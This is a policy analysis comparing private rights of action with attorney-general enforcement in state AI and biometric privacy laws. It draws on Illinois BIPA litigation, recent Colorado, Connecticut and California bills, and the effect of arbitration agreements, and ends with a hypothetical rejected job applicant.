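In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a mother sued after an amusement park took a fourteen-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the required notice and consent. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the family could sue over the violation alone, without showing any other harm. The Colorado applicant would want the same rule, which avoids the problem *TransUnion* creates in federal court. ACLU of Colorado's *Colorado Tech and Privacy Legislation* (2025) called it "a model for strong enforcement".

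Lawyers quickly began filing more cases. Goldberg and Hansen cite figures from a study for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, showing 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after, and more than 200 in the next. The possible damages also grew in 2023, when the same court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that a company commits a new violation each time it scans an employee's finger without consent. White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each.

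The Illinois legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way. For 9,500 employees, that would mean $9.5 million for negligent violations or $47.5 million for reckless ones. The amendment removed the most extreme liability but kept the right to sue and the rule in *Rosenbach*.

Evidence that the act changed companies' behavior comes mostly from a few famous cases. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a face recognition database from photos on the internet, settled a suit by the ACLU by agreeing not to sell access to the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over its face recognition system and shut the system down in 2021, though it also had other reasons for doing so. Little is known about the act's effect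 on ordinary employers. The law was already more than ten years old when the wave of suits began after 2019, which suggests that the right to sue hadn't made all of them comply.

Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. The state didn't bring its first case until 2022, more than a decade after the law took effect, which helps explain why EFF prefers the Illinois approach. That case, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, ended in 2024 with a $1.4 billion settlement, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. But before 2022, public enforcement did nothing for workers whose employers took their fingerprints without asking.

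Colorado's privacy act, which since July 2025 has required companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, also leaves enforcement entirely to the attorney general and district attorneys. Goldberg and Hansen point out that the main federal privacy laws for medical and financial data don't allow private suits either. AI laws are similarly divided. Stortz, Callen and Love explained in *Litigation Minute* that Tennessee lets people sue over unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness, while Utah leaves its AI disclosure law to a state agency. The groups can fairly say that civil-rights laws usually let victims sue, but privacy laws are too mixed to support the same claim.

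### The case against private suits

Goldberg and Hansen's main objection is that private lawyers make money from violations whether or not anyone was hurt. A lawyer can look for a small mistake that a company made thousands of times, multiply that number by a fixed sum, and demand a settlement. They write that lawyers sued car dealers in California for writing "APR" instead of "Annual Percentage Rate". People filed 2,788 cases in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before, under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which allows up to $1,500 per message.

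Even an innocent company may settle such a case. If White Castle had thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, a 5 percent chance of owing $17 billion would still have been an expected loss of $850 million. Illinois judges can award less than the maximum, but few companies would want to rely on that.

The objection is good against large fixed damages that multiply with each violation, but much weaker against private suits in general. Under Title VII, someone who proves disparate impact can win a job and back pay but no punitive damages. Even for intentional discrimination, the law caps compensatory and punitive damages together at $300,000 per person. Goldberg and Hansen also overstate their legal support when they write that the Supreme Court held that *Spokeo* should be dismissed. The Court only sent the case back to the lower court.

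Their figures on who gains are also less damning than they look. They report that plaintiffs in Illinois class actions received $506 on average and lawyers $11.5 million, but the first number appears to be per person and the second per case. If 45,000 people received $506 each, they would share nearly $23 million, about twice what the lawyers got. Still, $506 is a modest return for someone whose rights a company violated, and about half of the $1,000 in the statute. A class settlement can also prevent a member with a more serious injury from suing later.

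Goldberg and Hansen argue that public officials' power to investigate before suing matters especially with AI, because a developer, an employer and a user might each be responsible for an error. They cite California's attorney general, who said in 2021 that 75 percent of companies notified of privacy violations fixed them. The figure shows that many companies cooperate once an official contacts them, but the groups worry about violations the office never found, which it doesn't measure.

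Private suits can also lead to inconsistent rulings. After Illinois amended its biometric law, federal trial judges there disagreed about whether the new limit applied to cases already filed, which mattered a great deal financially to the companies involved. Appeals courts can settle such disputes, but an attorney general who writes rules can give companies an answer sooner, even if individuals can also sue.

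Small companies have the most to fear from uncertainty. Thierer quoted a venture capital analyst who said some startups don't have a full-time lawyer. Title VII deals with this by exempting employers with fewer than fifteen workers, but a similar exemption might not satisfy opponents of private suits. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that would have let people sue only data brokers and companies handling data on at least 100,000 residents, and only for two years. The governor vetoed it anyway, citing "fear and concern among many small businesses".

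Goldberg and Hansen accept that people whom AI has injured should be able to sue under existing laws. So they disagree with the groups about people like the Colorado applicant, who was owed an explanation and never got one. Goldberg and Hansen would say that the applicant has suffered no injury. The groups would reply that the applicant can't find out whether there was an injury without the explanation.

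## What the groups asked for in Colorado, Connecticut and California, and what they got

In Colorado and Connecticut, the groups got several of the notices they wanted but not the right to sue over a missing one.

### Colorado

Colorado's first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, gave companies a duty of care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and gave people notices, explanations and appeals. Only the attorney general could enforce it. The joint letter of December 10, 2024 asked legislators to let consumers and district attorneys sue too. According to EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024), the 13 signers also wanted to replace the duty of care with an outright ban on algorithmic discrimination. They asked legislators to keep the law's impact assessments, in which companies test their systems for discrimination risks, and to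 remove what Consumer Reports called "overbroad rebuttable presumptions and affirmative defenses".

The legislature rewrote the law before it took effect. Sponsors introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, 2026, and the session was due to end on May 13. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reported that at the Senate committee hearing on May 5, supporters stressed that the governor's working group had spent six months on the compromise and warned that significant amendments would undermine it. Critics asked for a private right of action because of the attorney general's limited resources, and attacked the cure period. The committee approved the bill unanimously. The bill then passed the Senate 34-1 and the House 57-6, and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

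The Colorado General Assembly rejected both of the letter's requests on enforcement. District attorneys can normally enforce the state's consumer protection act alongside the attorney general, but the legislature made the new law's duties enforceable "exclusively by the attorney general without regard to any other provision" in that title of the state code. The new law also drops the impact assessments and the duty of care, and it doesn't replace the duty of care with a ban on discrimination. The groups did better on defenses, because a company can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that it complied with the new law.

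The law also helps people who sue for discrimination under older statutes. A court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract can't make one of them cover the other's share of the damages. Without that rule, a software company with a strong market position could make every employer that bought its product pay for its mistakes. The law makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the product in a way the developer never intended, if the developer supplied the required documentation.

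After losing in the legislature, the groups tried to influence the attorney general's draft rules. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed comments on October 26, and EPIC's Kara Williams testified at a hearing the same day. The rules were still a draft in late October, so one condition for lifting the April court order against enforcement had not been met. If the order is still in force on January 1, 2027, companies will have new duties that nobody can enforce.

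### Connecticut's two failed bills

Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 of 2024 also would have left enforcement to the attorney general and, until mid-2026, given companies 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, the attorney general could not have brought a case over conduct that the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities was already pursuing. The Senate passed the bill, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it.

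The 2025 version of Connecticut's SB 2 ruled out both individual suits and class actions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). EPIC proposed deleting the clause that blocked them, which would have restored the "traditional consumer protection remedies".

Those remedies are strong. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) explains that a Connecticut consumer can ordinarily seek punitive damages and attorney's fees, and can bring a class action. But the consumer must have suffered an "ascertainable loss of money or property", so EPIC's amendment would not have helped many applicants whose only complaint was a missing notice. To cover them, the bill would have needed its own statutory damages, which EPIC didn't ask for in its testimony.

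A coalition statement published by the ACLU of Connecticut asked the state to add the human rights commission and "local district attorneys" as enforcers of the law, in addition to allowing private suits. Its signers included the Connecticut AFL-CIO and the state conference of the NAACP. They seem to have copied the mention of district attorneys from the Colorado letter, since Connecticut's local prosecutors are called state's attorneys. Adding the commission was the more practical idea, because it already investigates job discrimination and could have looked at a missing notice and a biased result together.

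The groups took different positions on the bill itself. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), the ACLU would support it only with amendments, while the NAACP opposed it without them. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association supported it, largely because it preserved people's existing claims. The association's support for a bill that created no new right to sue contrasts with opponents' frequent claim that private suits mainly benefit lawyers.

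The bill left out private suits, and the Business Software Alliance welcomed the attorney general's exclusive enforcement authority. The governor's economic development commissioner still objected to all the regulatory sections, arguing that existing law was enough and that companies might leave the state. The bill passed the Senate and died in the House.

Consumer Reports also pointed out that the bill covered only software that altered the outcome of a decision, and that an outsider such as the attorney general would struggle to know what the outcome would have been without the software. Private suits would not have solved this problem, because an applicant suing alone would have had the same difficulty and fewer investigators.

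### What Connecticut enacted in 2026

Senate Bill 5 of 2026 was narrower, covering automated decisions only in employment, though it added rules on chatbots, social media and other subjects. Rochelle Palache of SEIU 32BJ, a union of building-service workers, called it a "promising start" and asked for a private right of action for workers harmed by AI decisions, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026). Another union, CWA Local 1298, wanted the law to require employers to bargain over AI, but the report's summary of its testimony mentions no request for private suits.

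According to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 32-4 and the House 131-17, and Lamont signed it on May 27. It became Public Act 26-15. From October 1, 2027, an employer that uses software to make or substantially influence a decision about a worker or applicant must give written notice beforehand. The notice must state the software's trade name and purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it will analyze, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the notice requirement, and may give employers 60 days to cure violations that occur by the end of 2027.

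Palache's request failed, and Connecticut moved further toward enforcement by the attorney general alone. Wiggin and Dana counted four state consumer protection provisions that only the attorney general could enforce before the 2026 session and twelve after it. Seven of the eight new ones concern technology. Many of them give enforcement solely to the attorney general, remove the usual right to sue, and provide that nothing in the section creates a new one.

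Lawyers have given conflicting descriptions of the act's rules on chatbots for minors. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) includes the chatbot rules for adults in its list of sections closed to private suits but omits section 6, which protects minors, so a reader could conclude that a teenager's family may sue. Wiggin and Dana list section 6 among the provisions that only the attorney general can enforce, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also says the chatbot rules create no private right of action. Wiggin and Dana's reading is much more likely to be right, because Faegre Drinker's article also attributes to the act a mandatory one-year cure period and a defense for companies that find their own violations, both of which match the failed 2025 bill.

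The confusion is understandable, because the same act leaves its social media rules for minors open to ordinary consumer suits from 2028. Another 2026 Connecticut law lets victims of synthetic intimate images sue. So the legislature rejected private enforcement for hiring software, but not for technology law in general.

### California

California legislators have proposed both private and public enforcement. A 2023 version of Assembly Bill 331 would have let people sue a deployer whose automated tool discriminated against them, if they could prove actual harm. A missing notice alone would not have been grounds to sue. The bill died in the Assembly's appropriations committee. Its successor, Assembly Bill 2930, left enforcement to public officials and failed at the end of the 2024 session without a final Senate vote. Assembly Bill 1018 of 2025 also relied on public enforcement but divided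 it among several state and local offices. It passed the Assembly, and its author held it over to 2026 instead of seeking a Senate vote.

The California Labor Federation sponsored a separate bill, Senate Bill 7 (the No Robo Bosses Act). It would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and restricted the use of those systems in discipline and firing. The state's Labor Commissioner could have enforced it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and covered even harmless tools. A different enforcement clause would not have answered that objection, because it concerned the duties themselves. Supporters tried again in 2026 with Senate Bill 947.

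On the day of that veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. Someone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A few months later, Connecticut let only its attorney general bring this kind of claim.

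One possible explanation is that chatbot laws affect fewer businesses. A few companies run companion chatbots, while a hiring law can affect any employer that buys screening software, including small firms that legislators hear from often. Injuries are also easier to recognize when a chatbot has encouraged a child to self-harm. But Connecticut legislators heard about similar cases and still chose exclusive state enforcement, so these differences can't be the whole explanation.

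### What the unions' model asks for

CWA's *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026) lists criteria for good bills rather than providing a draft statute. It calls for disclosure, bias testing, human review and a right for unions to independently evaluate hiring and management software. It also calls for a ban on using such software to identify or penalize union organizers. It contains nothing on private suits, damages or attorney's fees. It cites Colorado's 2024 law as a good example, noting only that "enforcement mechanisms are included in the bill".

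That omission matters because CWA's *AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers members a factsheet on model legislation to "grade current policy against". A member who graded bills by the criteria alone could give high marks to one that only the attorney general could enforce. Unions may care less about lawsuits, because a union with a contract can file a grievance and bargain over software. Job applicants usually have no union to do either for them.

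| Measure | Who may sue, and for what | Money and attorney's fees | Unions or other representatives | Forced arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Attorney general, for missing notices, explanations or reviews | Civil penalties to the state | No right to sue | Not addressed |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, hiring rules | Attorney general, for missing notices | Civil penalties to the state | No right to sue | Not addressed |
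| EPIC's amendments to Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Attorney general, and consumers who lost money or property, for any violation | Actual and punitive damages, and fees | Class actions, but no special right for unions | Not addressed |
| California SB 243, chatbots | People injured by any violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and fees | No special right for unions | Not addressed |
| CWA criteria | Not addressed | Not addressed | Union may evaluate the software; suits not addressed | Not addressed |

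### Why arbitration could empty the right

The last column matters because many companies require people to give up their right to go to court and have a private arbitrator decide disputes instead. Most of these arbitration agreements also contain a class waiver, which makes each person bring a claim alone. Job applicants can be bound too. In *Circuit City v. Adams*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2001, the agreement was part of the job application form.

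Suppose an employer failed to notify 2,000 applicants, and a statute gave each of them $1,000. A class action could cost the employer $2 million. With a class waiver, each applicant would have to find out about the violation and start a separate case. If twenty did so and won, the employer would pay $20,000, plus fees if the statute provided for them. The legislature would have granted the same right in both cases. (These figures are invented.)

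A state can't easily fix this, because the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally overrides state laws that disfavor arbitration. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers can enforce class-action waivers against their workers. California passed a law to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2023. Congress could create an exception, as it did in 2022 for sexual harassment and sexual assault claims.

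Class waivers have sometimes backfired on companies. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own agreement required, which meant paying roughly $9.5 million in filing fees. But lawyers had to find and sign up thousands of couriers to do this, and applicants who never received a notice would be much harder to find.

Public enforcement avoids the problem of arbitration agreements. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a worker's arbitration agreement doesn't bind the EEOC, because the agency never signed it, and the same reasoning should apply to a state attorney general. California's Private Attorneys General Act also provides a partial way around arbitration. It lets a worker sue for penalties on the state's behalf, including for violations against coworkers, and an employer can't make the worker waive that right entirely. The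 groups could ask for a similar provision in an AI law, which would help people bound by arbitration agreements more than the consumer remedies EPIC requested in Connecticut.

### A rejected applicant in Colorado and Connecticut

Suppose a 58-year-old applies for an accounting job in Denver in February 2027. Software ranks the applicants, and the employer interviews only the top twenty. This applicant isn't among them and gets a rejection email that doesn't mention the software, with no explanation afterward.

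Colorado lets an employer give the advance notice through a prominent link near the application form, so the applicant should first check the employer's website. If there was no link, the employer has broken the law, and it commits a second violation if thirty days pass without an explanation. Only the attorney general can sue over these violations, or if the employer unlawfully refuses the applicant's later request to correct wrong data or have a person review the decision.

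The applicant can bring a discrimination claim if there is evidence that the software ranked older people lower, but must file a charge with the state's civil rights agency or the EEOC before going to court. The claim can name both the employer and the software company. The new law requires both to keep compliance records for at least three years, and the applicant's lawyers could demand those records as evidence once the suit was under way.

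If a court awarded $100,000 and found the employer 70 percent at fault, the employer would owe $70,000 and the software company $30,000. The new law doesn't make either responsible for the other's share. If the software company went bankrupt, the applicant might lose the $30,000 unless older law made the employer liable for the whole sum.

If the same thing happened in Hartford in November 2027, the employer would have to give written notice before the decision, and again only the attorney general could sue if it didn't. The applicant would first take an age discrimination claim to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. The employer couldn't defend itself by blaming the software, but Ropes & Gray notes that the commission and the courts may consider how well the employer tested it for bias and what it did about the results.

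In either state, the applicant might also have a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act if the software company had compiled a report from outside sources. An employer must give an applicant a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant can sue if the employer doesn't. The claim would depend on whether the ranking legally counted as a consumer report, which software companies are likely to dispute.

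If the software had instead misread the applicant's employment dates, with no sign of age bias and no outside report, the applicant would probably have no claim in either state and could only complain to the attorney general.
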